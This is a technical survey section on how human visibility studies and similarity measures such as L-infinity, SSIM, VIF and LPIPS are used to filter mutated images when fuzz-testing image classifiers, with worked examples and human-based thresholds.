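*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests how visible noise is in photographs of faces. Volunteers identified the altered picture 88.3% of the time when pixels could change by up to 16 levels and 60.8% of the time at 8 levels. At 4 levels they did no better than chance, so that limit kept the change imperceptible in these photographs, at least for this kind of noise.

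At higher limits, visibility depends strongly on the kind of noise. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks, all limited to 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. If the limit alone determined visibility, all four would be near 50%. Because everyone had to select half the images, the percentages rank the attacks but don't show how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

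Researchers also disagree about what counts as a small change. In a survey on spotting alterations, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses a change of 8 levels as its example of a "highly perturbed" image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) calls changes of the same size small but makes "no claim of invisibility", since some are visible on close inspection. Measured by LPIPS, a learned metric of visual similarity, these changes are about as large as those from cropping two pixels and resizing the picture. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a shared procedure for such studies. Each participant rates how modified 106 images look, and six of the items check for inattention.

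All this recent evidence concerns whether people notice a change, so it does not replicate the relabelling experiments by Sharif and Tramèr. The closest test of labels under a small limit is in a slightly older paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It reports that people mislabelled about 10% of attacked pictures from the CIFAR-10 benchmark for L-infinity, which usually limits each pixel's change to 8 levels. The study classed 727 of 10,000 pictures as invalid after the attack. In 39% of those (about 280), most people made the same mistake as the network.

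Much of that 10% may be unrelated to the attack. Sharif's participants mislabelled 7% to 9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, which are tiny and sometimes hard to make out. A limit of 8 levels therefore seems to preserve most labels, but a tester cannot assume it preserves all of them.

Somewhat larger changes can alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues cite one experiment in which a change of 16 levels made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and another in which changes of 32 levels could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, although random noise of the same size would have neither effect.

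L0 is harder to defend by proposing a lower limit. If changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, a safe limit for digits must be below 20, and how far below depends on the digit and on where the changed pixels are.

Lower limits also increase false rejections. Salamati and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand small L-infinity changes to digits. When the training limit was 0.05, a simple gradient attack of that size never succeeded. Their own search, in which a person chose the closest images, found readable failures for 46.7% of the digits, though it had the advantage of no distance limit. A tester who filtered at 0.05 would have rejected any of these failures that lay further away.

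## SSIM, VIF and LPIPS: measures built to follow human perception

Pixel norms compare two images one position at a time, while people look at edges, shapes and textures. Long before testers began fuzzing neural networks, engineers working on image compression developed SSIM and VIF to predict how bad a picture would look without asking viewers every time. LPIPS is newer and uses a trained neural network. All three compare an altered image with its original, so a tester can filter images with any of them instead of L0 or L-infinity.

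### SSIM: brightness, contrast and structure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM, the structural similarity index. They reason that lighting changes how bright an object looks but not its shape, so a measure should separate brightness and contrast from the pattern that remains, which they call structure. For a patch x of the seed and the patch y at the same place in the mutant, SSIM multiplies three scores:

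- brightness = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)
- contrast = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)
- structure = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

Here μ is the mean of a patch and σ its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The covariance σxy is positive if bright pixels in one patch tend to line up with bright pixels in the other, and negative if they line up with dark ones. The constants prevent division by zero in black or flat patches. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual choices are C1 = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C2 = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C3 = C2/2, which simplify the product to

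SSIM = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2))

A program computes SSIM in a small window, commonly 11 × 11 pixels, at every position in the image and averages the results. The average lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 only for identical images (*DSSIM*, 2022).

The covariance term is worth checking when copying the SSIM formula, because *Image-Based Benchmarking and Visualization for Large-Scale Global Optimization* (2020) prints the simplified version with σxσy where σxy belongs. With this error, any two patches with the same mean and standard deviation get a perfect score, even if their content differs.

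A faint version of the nine-pixel stroke shows how SSIM separates two changes that L-infinity rates the same:

```
seed             12 levels brighter    noise of 12 levels
76   88   76     88  100   88          88  100   64
76   88   76     88  100   88          64   88   88
76   88   76     88  100   88          88   76   64
```

L-infinity is 12 for both mutants. The seed has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 6, and both mutants have a covariance of 36 with it. The formula gives:

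| Mutant | Mean | Standard deviation | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 levels brighter | 92 | 6 | 0.990 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Noise of 12 levels | 80 | 13.4 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.595 | 0.475 |

The stroke is still visible in the brighter patch but hard to find in the noisy one. Adding the same noise to the original stroke, with its values of 20 and 200, gives an SSIM of 0.991, because this stroke is fifteen times as strong as the previous one and the noise barely disturbs it.

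Wang and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a boat. They altered it in five ways, each with a mean squared error (the average of the squared pixel differences) of 210, so all five versions are the same L2 distance from the original. SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform change in brightness, 0.92 after a contrast stretch, 0.77 with black and white specks, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy compression. DeepHunter's rule with MindArmour's values would accept both the brightened picture and the specked one. The brightness change is about 14.5 levels, well under the limit of 51. The specks cover at most about 1.3% of the pixels, if black and white are equally common, and the rule allows any change to up to 2% of them.

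SSIM penalises the same brightness change far more in dark areas than in lighter ones. Raising a grey patch from 80 to 92 gives an SSIM of 0.99, but raising a black patch from 0 to 12 gives 6.5 / (144 + 6.5) = 0.04, although few people would consider the second change severe. MNIST digits are mostly black background, so an SSIM filter can reject them after a slight lightening that leaves the digit clear. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) warns more generally that the index can give unexpected, unintuitive and sometimes undefined results, on both synthetic patches and real pictures. It also notes that nobody defined which colour space the input should use.

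The pixel scale can cause errors here too. If a tester scales images to the range 0 to 1 but leaves the constants at their values for 0 to 255, the constants are far larger than the other terms in the formula. The stroke that moved one pixel to the right then scores 0.99 instead of the −0.49 it gets with the correct constants.

### VIF: how much of the original's information survives

Two of SSIM's inventors, Hamid Sheikh and Alan Bovik, published VIF (visual information fidelity) in 2006. It treats the mutant as a message about the seed that has passed through a noisy channel, and estimates what fraction of the seed's detail a viewer could still recover:

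1. Split both images into patterns of different sizes, from coarse shapes to fine texture.
2. In each small region, fit the mutant as a weaker or stronger copy of the seed plus unrelated noise. Call the strength of the copy g and the variance of the noise σv².
3. Add a small fixed amount of noise, with variance σn², to stand for the imprecision of the eye.
4. Calculate how many bits of information about the seed a viewer could get from the mutant, and divide by the number available from the seed itself.

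A simpler version, VIFp, works directly on pixel values. With g = σxy / σx² and σv² = σy² − g × σxy, it is

VIF = sum of log₂(1 + g²σx² / (σv² + σn²)) / sum of log₂(1 + σx² / σn²)

where the sums run over all regions and sizes. For the faint stroke, with the eye's noise variance σn² set to 2 as is common in this version, the brighter mutant has g = 1 and σv² = 0, so VIF is exactly 1. The noisy mutant also has g = 1, but σv² = 180 − 36 = 144. VIF is then log₂(1 + 36/146) / log₂(1 + 36/2) = 0.32 / 4.25 = 0.07, so only 7% of the information survives.

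VIF ignores uniform changes in brightness until pixels reach pure black or white. It can also exceed 1, as when doubling the faint stroke's contrast gives 1.46 because the stroke becomes easier to make out than in the seed. A tester who sets only a minimum VIF will therefore accept contrast increases of any size as long as no pixels clip.

Treating the original stroke as a single region gives these scores for the mutants from earlier sections:

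| Mutant of the stroke (20 and 200) | L-infinity | SSIM | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 12 levels brighter | 12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise of 12 levels | 12 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Centre pixel painted out | 180 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Every pixel set to 110 | 90 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Whole stroke moved one pixel to the right | 180 | −0.49 | 0 |

The blank grey square scores higher than the moved stroke on SSIM, and both score zero on VIF (programs usually treat a negative correlation as no information). Any threshold on either measure that accepts the moved stroke therefore also accepts the blank square. Thin strokes are the worst case, since a smooth patch of sky hardly changes when it moves by a pixel. Still, a tool that filters by SSIM, as DeepEvolution does, has to compare images before moving them or move the reference image too.

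### LPIPS: comparing what a network computes

The developers of LPIPS, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, started from an observation about image classifiers. The numbers that a classifier computes on the way to its answer, called activations, respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. Two pictures that look alike should therefore produce similar activations. The name stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, although a higher value means *less* similar. The calculation goes as follows:

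1. Run both images through a trained network and record the activations at several layers. Each layer holds a grid of positions, with a list of activations (one per channel) at each position.
2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one list from the other, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add the layers together.

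As a formula, with ŷ and ŷ₀ for the scaled activations of the two images, w for the weights, and H and W for the height and width of layer l:

d = Σₗ (1 / (HₗWₗ)) × Σ over positions ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. Suppose one position has two channels, with activations (3, 4) for the seed and (4, 3) for the mutant. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second channel matters less to people and has a weight of 0.5, the contribution drops to 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If the mutant's activations were (6, 8), the position would contribute nothing, because scaling preserves only the ratio between channels.

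The weights were fitted to human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements, most of them from people who saw a 64 × 64 patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour changes, warping, compression and the flawed output of other networks. For VGG, one of three networks they tried, they fitted 1,472 weights and left the network itself unchanged.

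Even without fitted weights, the networks matched human judgments better than the older measures. Averaged over six sets of patches, AlexNet matched the human choices 68.9% of the time, against 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. Guessing would give 50%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. SSIM may have done no better than L2 because many of the distortions moved or warped the patch, which SSIM was not designed to handle. Zhang and colleagues also note that pairs that are far apart by a network's measure but close by SSIM usually contain blur.

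Retraining the whole network on the human choices improved its score on artificial distortions but lowered it on the output of real image-processing software. Adjusting the weights lightly was safer. The evidence is mixed on whether a better classifier makes a better measure. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with features better suited to recognising objects tended to agree more with people. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that better classifiers can agree less with people, and proposes a measure that needs no deep network.

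### Eighteen viewers and 360 attacked pictures

Most tests of these measures use blurred or compressed pictures, which differ from images altered to fool a classifier. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) built a collection of such altered images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They cropped twelve ImageNet photographs to 299 × 299 pixels and attacked each with six gradient-based methods at five strengths, which gave 360 images. In a controlled viewing room, eighteen people with no special training saw each attacked picture beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

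The researchers compared the average ratings with fifteen existing measures and three pixel distances. They report two kinds of correlation. The first, which uses a fitted curve, shows how accurately a measure predicts the ratings, while the second shows only how well it ranks the images. They did not include LPIPS.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Correlation of rank order |
|---|---|---|
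| MAD (best of the fifteen) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| VIF | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD ("most apparent distortion") uses one method for barely visible damage and another for obvious damage. L-infinity came last by a wide margin, which is a problem for every tool that relies on it. This may be partly because attacks that concentrate their changes in a few pixels can have a high L-infinity without looking bad.

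Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that perceptual measures should replace them. Their results don't support this for L2. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is L2 on a logarithmic scale, so for images of equal size a larger L2 always means a lower PSNR. The two therefore have equally strong rank correlations, and PSNR's is the second best in the table. Rank correlation is the relevant score for a filter with a single threshold, because such a filter uses only the order of the images. On that score, only MAD, of the fifteen measures, beat L2, and both SSIM and VIF did worse.

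The high correlations are also partly due to the study's design. For one attack, the strongest setting was 200 times the weakest, and any measure that grows with attack strength will correlate well over such a wide range. The study included no blurred, shifted or uniformly brightened pictures, so its results can't be used to rank the measures for a fuzzer that makes such changes.

### What the correlation of 0.94 describes

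*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested LPIPS on a wider range of attacks. These added noise, warped pictures slightly, changed their colours or altered them through JPEG compression. Two further attacks, PPGD and LPA, search for the most damaging image within a limit on LPIPS itself. Online participants saw an original and an attacked picture for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a check, it included pairs of identical pictures, which participants called different 4.1% of the time.

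| Attack | Three limits tested | "Different" answers |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7%, 11% and 39% |
| Slight warping (StAdv) | 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8%, 17% and 37% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14%, 42% and 75% |
| PPGD, limited by LPIPS | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7%, 9% and 25% |
| LPA, limited by LPIPS | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14%, 27% and 45% |

For each attack at each strength, Laidlaw and colleagues then calculated the average LPIPS distance between paired images and the share of "different" answers. With LPIPS computed from AlexNet, the correlation between the two was 0.94, higher than for SSIM or L2. Even with an untrained network, the correlation was higher than for L2.

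The 0.94 therefore describes groups of images, and suggests that LPIPS can predict how visible a type of change will be on average. It doesn't give an error rate for a filter, which has to accept or reject one image at a time, because errors in opposite directions on individual images cancel out in an average. Sen and colleagues compared changes to the same photograph and found that both SSIM and distances between internal activations match human perception poorly.

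The study still supports LPIPS for testers who mix several kinds of mutation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that L2 and L-infinity assign very different distances to noise, warping and recolouring that people find about equally visible, while LPIPS assigns similar ones. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover changes that would otherwise each need a separate pixel limit. As indirect support, a classifier trained against LPIPS-limited attacks correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five other kinds of attack, compared with 12.3% for one trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L-infinity attacks.

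Limits don't transfer between versions of LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the learned weights in Zhang's formula and took the square root of the sum. Their limit of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 0.25 in Zhang's formula with all weights set to 1, and to some other number with the learned weights. The scale also depends on the network, and distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from the larger ResNet-50.

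### Fooling the network behind the measure

LPIPS relies on a neural network, the same kind of system that the tester suspects of making mistakes. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the attacks PPGD and LPA had the same limit of 0.5, measured with the same AlexNet, yet people noticed 9% of the changes made by PPGD and 27% of those made by LPA. LPA was also the stronger attack on classifiers. A good search can evidently find changes that are more visible to people than their LPIPS distance suggests.

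Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked the newer learned measures directly. These measures mostly use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, or DINO, which learns from pictures alone. DreamSim combines three such networks and adds training on human choices. The test was again to pick which of two images people had found closer to a reference image, this time from a collection of computer-generated pictures called NIGHTS. The attacker could change every colour value of the reference image by up to 4 levels:

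| Measure | Agrees with people, no attack | Agrees with people, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| Robust CLIP, adjusted on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% |

A score near zero is much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it means the attacker can control the answer almost every time. LipSim and R-LPIPS are earlier attempts to build measures that resist such attacks, but in both, gaining resistance lowered agreement with human judgments on unaltered images.

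Croce and colleagues avoided most of that drawback. They repeatedly searched for the small change that moved CLIP's output furthest, then adjusted the network to keep its output for the changed picture close to its output for the original. Before any training on human choices, the robust versions agreed with people more often than the originals did, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points for most of the CLIP networks. The researchers suspect that the robust training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. But the protection is uneven, and on the small patches that Zhang and colleagues had collected, the same robust CLIP's agreement with people fell from 74.9% to 30.2% under attack.

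These attacks matter mainly for tools that follow gradients, since a fuzzer that blurs and brightens at random doesn't search for changes that fool the measure. A change computed to mislead the tested classifier may also disturb the network behind the measure, and the filter would then discard an invisible change that exposes a real failure. If the tool searches for failures under an LPIPS limit, the search directly favors changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates.

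Computing LPIPS with the tested network is even riskier. Laidlaw and colleagues do this in some of their attacks, partly because it avoids the need for a second network. Tramèr and colleagues showed that some networks are insensitive to the few pixels that turn a 3 into a 5. If LPIPS used such a network's activations, the distance between the two digits could be small, and the filter would accept the mutant because of the weakness that the test should reveal.

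### Calibration, resolution and running time

Each of these measures reflects the pictures its designers checked it on. Wang and colleagues validated SSIM against ratings of 344 compressed photographs. LPIPS gets its weights from patches that contain no whole objects, chosen partly so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than meaning. Croce and colleagues found that such calibration can make a measure worse at another task. They used similarity to detect sexually explicit images, giving each picture the label of its nearest match in a labelled collection. Their robust CLIP detected 92.2% of the explicit pictures before the extra training on NIGHTS and 85.0% after it, although that training had raised its agreement with people on NIGHTS.

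Image size affects these measures more than it affects pixel norms. An 11 × 11 window covers 15% of an MNIST digit but only 0.24% of a 224 × 224 photograph, so SSIM compares large parts of the digit but fine texture in the photograph. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) adds that common SSIM programs differ in design, so a threshold tuned with one may not suit another. The usual AlexNet version of LPIPS shrinks a 32 × 32 image to a single position by the third layer, and a 28 × 28 digit is too small to pass through at all. Testers have to enlarge such images first, and the amount of enlargement affects the score.

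LPIPS handles movement better than SSIM, but it still gave the two-pixel crop mentioned earlier about the same distance as pixel changes of 8 levels.

Computing L-infinity takes one subtraction and one comparison per pixel. SSIM needs means, variances and a covariance in every window, and VIF needs them at several scales. LPIPS needs a full run of a network for each mutant, although the tool can store the seed's activations and reuse them. Since a fuzzer already runs the tested network on every mutant, adding AlexNet may be practical, while adding DreamSim, with its three large networks, may not be. LPIPS adds more computation to a gradient search. An ordinary gradient attack with T steps needs T forward and T backward runs of the classifier, while the fast version of LPA, with a separate network for LPIPS, needs 3T + 1 forward and 2T + 1 backward runs.

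### Similarity to the seed and the seed's label

Even with a perfect measure of perceived similarity, a tester still could not tell whether a changed image keeps its label. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a conspicuous patch stuck onto a picture without altering what the picture shows. A limit on LPIPS would reject many such tests because the change is visible.

The opposite error, scoring two images as similar when their meaning differs, is more dangerous, and averaging makes it likely. In the street scene with the swapped traffic light, the 31 × 31 patch overlaps at most 1,681 of the photograph's 45,796 window positions. If SSIM were zero in all of them and the rest of the photograph stayed the same, the average would still be 0.96. The boat with black and white specks scored 0.77, although it is still easy to recognize. LPIPS also averages over positions, so it dilutes small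 but decisive changes in the same way.

The proof by Tramèr and colleagues that no easily built distance can match human labels applies here as well. SSIM, VIF and LPIPS can reduce particular errors of the pixel norms, and each brings errors of its own:

| Measure | Detects | Misses or misjudges | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many pixels changed | How much they changed and where; rates a faint overall brightening as a maximal change | Almost nothing to compute; the tester must decide whether to count pixels or colour values |
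| L-infinity | The largest single change | How many pixels changed and in what pattern; rates a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge as a large change | Almost nothing to compute; depends on the pixel scale |
| SSIM | Loss of local pattern, such as noise on a faint texture | Small decisive changes in a large picture; rates shifts and slight lightening of black areas as severe damage | Statistics for every window; depends on window size, constants and colour conversion |
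| VIF | Blur, noise and lost detail | Uniform changes in brightness; rates shifts as lost information | Statistics at several sizes; depends on the noise assumed for the eye |
| LPIPS | Changes in edges, textures and parts of objects, including blur | Changes that its network ignores or that its averaging dilutes; attacks can distort the score | One network run per mutant; depends on the network, its weights and the image size |

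## Setting a threshold from human performance: the method of Hu and colleagues

A tester who filters images by a better similarity measure, such as VIF or LPIPS, still has to choose a limit. MindArmour's developers give no reason for their limits of 0.02 and 0.2. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit from human performance. They alter images by varying amounts, find the amount at which people start to make more mistakes, and require a network to stay reliable up to that point. Their concern is safety in systems such as self-driving cars, where software takes over a task from people and should see at least as well as they did.

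### Two requirements and one score

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, concerns accuracy. The second, prediction-preservation, concerns whether the network gives the same answer before and after the change:

- accuracy on images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least the accuracy on the originals
- the share of unchanged answers for Δv ≤ t_p must be at least the share for Δv ≤ ε

Here Δv is the amount of visual change, from 0 to 1; t_c and t_p are the thresholds set from human performance; and ε is a value so small that the image has hardly changed. Engineers can check the second requirement on unlabelled images.

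A network can meet one requirement and fail the other. If it classifies a van as a car both with and without frost added to the image, its prediction is unchanged but wrong both times. If ten correct answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become correct, its accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed.

Hu and colleagues define Δv as 1 − VIF, and set it to 0 when VIF exceeds 1 or when VSNR, another image quality measure, indicates that the change is invisible. They do not measure the change by the transformation's settings because the same setting can help one picture and ruin another. Brightening, for example, brings out objects in a dark photograph but hides them in a pale one. Noise of 12 levels gives a Δv of 0.51 on the original nine-pixel stroke and 0.93 on its faint version, although L-infinity is 12 for both. Like VIF, Δv can miss changes that strengthen contrast.

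### Two thousand people, 200 milliseconds per picture

Hu and colleagues started with 50 transformations from two software collections. They checked these against CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision, and found that 45 could correspond to a real hazard. Of those, 31 could vary smoothly in strength. They tested eight: changes to the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. None of the eight moves the picture, because VIF doesn't give meaningful scores when the picture has moved.

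About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of noise, and the participant answered "car" or "not car". The short display was meant to make the comparison with a network fair, since a network processes each picture only once. For each transformation, the researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures and had five people judge every picture. They collected 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals, and never showed one person two versions of the same picture. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the transformations.

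The limit t_c then comes from the answers in four steps:

1. Compute Δv for every pair of original and altered pictures, and sort the pairs into equal intervals between 0 and 1.
2. Compute people's accuracy in each interval and fit a smooth curve to reduce the effect of outliers.
3. In each interval, use a one-sided binomial test to check whether accuracy is significantly lower than on the originals.
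4. Find the first interval with a significant drop and take its upper end as t_c.

The procedure for t_p is the same, with the share of unchanged answers in place of accuracy.

The paper prints the stopping condition as a probability of at least 0.05, but a drop is ordinarily significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A reimplementation that applied the printed condition to ordinary p-values would usually stop at the first interval. Using the upper end of the interval as the limit includes the first pictures on which people did worse, so the lower end would be safer for a test filter.

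The threshold also depends on the number of answers. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on the original images. With 50 answers in an interval, the test detects a drop only once accuracy has fallen to 88%, while with 500 answers a fall to about 93% is enough. A small experiment therefore tends to produce a looser limit, which makes a requirement too demanding for the network and lets bad mutants through a filter.

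Hu and colleagues obtained these limits on Δv:

| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy (t_c) | ImageNet: same answer (t_p) | CIFAR-10: t_c | CIFAR-10: t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
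| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the running text of the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

Many of these limits are surprisingly high. At 0.98, only 2% of the original's information is intact as measured by VIF, yet people could still tell whether the blurred picture contained a car. But that task was easy. People asked to tell a van from a pickup would probably fail at a much lower value, so these limits can't be used to test a classifier that makes finer distinctions. The limits also describe average performance, so some individual pictures within them may already be unreadable.

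### What the requirements found

Hu and colleagues checked 13 networks, seven trained on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. None met either requirement with 95% confidence. This result is weaker for the ImageNet networks because their measurements were so uncertain. ResNet50, for example, fell from 99.53% accuracy on the originals to 99.08% under Gaussian noise, a gap of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the gap plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less, and here the sum is about 1.45. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, some gaps were far too large to be explained by uncertainty in the test. The network RLAT dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

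The earlier benchmarks ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C use five preset strengths for each transformation. Hu and colleagues found that for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, the ImageNet-C pictures cover only part of the range that people tolerate. For brightness, they go beyond that range, so the benchmark counts errors on pictures that people also get wrong.

The new tests changed some rankings. RLATAugMixNoJSD, another CIFAR-10 network, came second of seven on the benchmark's JPEG pictures and second under correctness-preservation, but last under prediction-preservation. Its predictions changed on about 6% of the compressed pictures, against 2% for the most consistent network. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so it did not reveal this inconsistency. Other examples are less convincing. Hu and colleagues write that their method ranks RLAT at the bottom for every transformation, including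 JPEG compression, but in their table it is fifth for accuracy on JPEG pictures and first for consistency. An ImageNet network that fell from first to fifth of six for Gaussian noise was only about a tenth of a percentage point behind the leaders, well within the uncertainty.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the limits depend on which pictures people saw. They recomputed the human curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant difference from the full results. A tester can therefore reuse a limit on new pictures from the same source, but not on pictures from a different source.

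### From cars to object detection and the whole range of change

The idea predates the 2022 paper. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020) addressed the same problem, that components which learn from data rarely have clear requirements. In *DecompoVision*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023) extended the method to object detection, where a network must find an object as well as name it. They measure human performance on each subtask separately and reuse the results for related tasks, which can cut experiment time by 33%. Splitting the task also reveals differences that are not visible in a single overall score. Two person detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, but one came closer to the requirement for finding people (0.81 against 0.77), and the other came closer to the requirement for naming what it had found (0.84 against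 0.73).

The largest follow-up is *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024). They tested 14 kinds of change with 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories instead of two. They compared people with 21 networks over the whole range of Δv from 0 to 1, rather than stopping at a limit. Under Gaussian noise, no network matched human accuracy over the whole range, although three exceeded it once Δv passed 0.85. ImageNet-C covered only 33% to 59% of the range for the nine changes it shares with their test set.

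Shen and colleagues also found that human accuracy falls in much the same way for four kinds of noise, and in much the same way for five kinds of blur. Experimenters can therefore measure human accuracy on one kind of noise and reuse the result for the other three. Most networks, however, performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, so a tester can use the same human limit for both but still has to run the network on each.

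A limit based on human performance does not establish that a car is safe. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) criticizes this line of work for not deriving its requirements from the safety objectives of the whole system. For example, people might misread 5% of pictures under light frost, an error rate that could be far too high for an emergency braking system.

### Calibrating alpha and beta

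A tester can adapt this idea to choose alpha and beta. DeepHunter's rule has two thresholds, so the tester needs a grid of alpha and beta values instead of a single curve. A filter accepts or rejects each mutant separately, so the tester should count bad mutants instead of looking for a drop in average accuracy.

All the figures in this example are invented. A tester fuzzes a network that reads handwritten digits, using random noise that varies in strength and in the number of pixels it affects. With the filter off, the run produces 600 failures. Five people look at each failing mutant for as long as they like and choose a digit or "not a digit". If at least four choose the seed's digit, the mutant has kept its label and is a usable failure. The tester also mixes in unaltered seeds as a control, since people misread some of those too.

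Each cell below gives the number of usable failures, followed by the number of all failures:

| Largest change to a pixel | 1–7 pixels changed | 8–15 pixels | 16–31 pixels | 32 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 levels | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 40 of 40 |
| 26–50 levels | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 115 of 120 |
| 51–76 levels | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 | 75 of 105 |
| 77–255 levels | 29 of 30 | 40 of 50 | 53 of 70 | 46 of 114 |

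The column boundaries match an alpha of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 for a 784-pixel digit, and the row boundaries match a beta of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The rule joins its limits with "or", so it accepts every cell that is in a column alpha allows or a row beta allows. With alpha at 0.01 and beta at 0.2, it accepts the first column and the top two rows, which hold 231 failures, including six that have lost their label.

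The unfiltered run contains 468 usable failures and 132 bad ones. The nine possible settings divide them as follows:

| Alpha | Beta | Failures accepted | False acceptances | Share of accepted | Usable failures kept | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90 | 1 | 1.1% | 89 | 379 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 231 | 6 | 2.6% | 225 | 243 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 366 | 37 | 10.1% | 329 | 139 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 156 | 11 | 7.1% | 145 | 323 |
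| 0.02 | 0.2 | 291 | 16 | 5.5% | 275 | 193 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 416 | 47 | 11.3% | 369 | 99 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 261 | 29 | 11.1% | 232 | 236 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 381 | 34 | 8.9% | 347 | 121 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 486 | 64 | 13.2% | 422 | 46 |

If the tester wants at most 5% of accepted failures to be false, two settings qualify. The one with alpha at 0.01 and beta at 0.2 keeps more usable failures, 225 against 89, but it still discards 243, more than half the total. MindArmour's values narrowly miss the 5% target. They would keep 50 more usable failures and let in 10 more false ones, which a tester with time to look through the results might accept.

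Loosening a limit can lower the share of false acceptances. With alpha at 0.02, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share from 7.1% to 5.5%, because nearly all the newly accepted mutants are good. A tester who tightens one threshold at a time can therefore move away from the best setting. Once people have labelled the mutants, making a table of every combination requires no more labelling.

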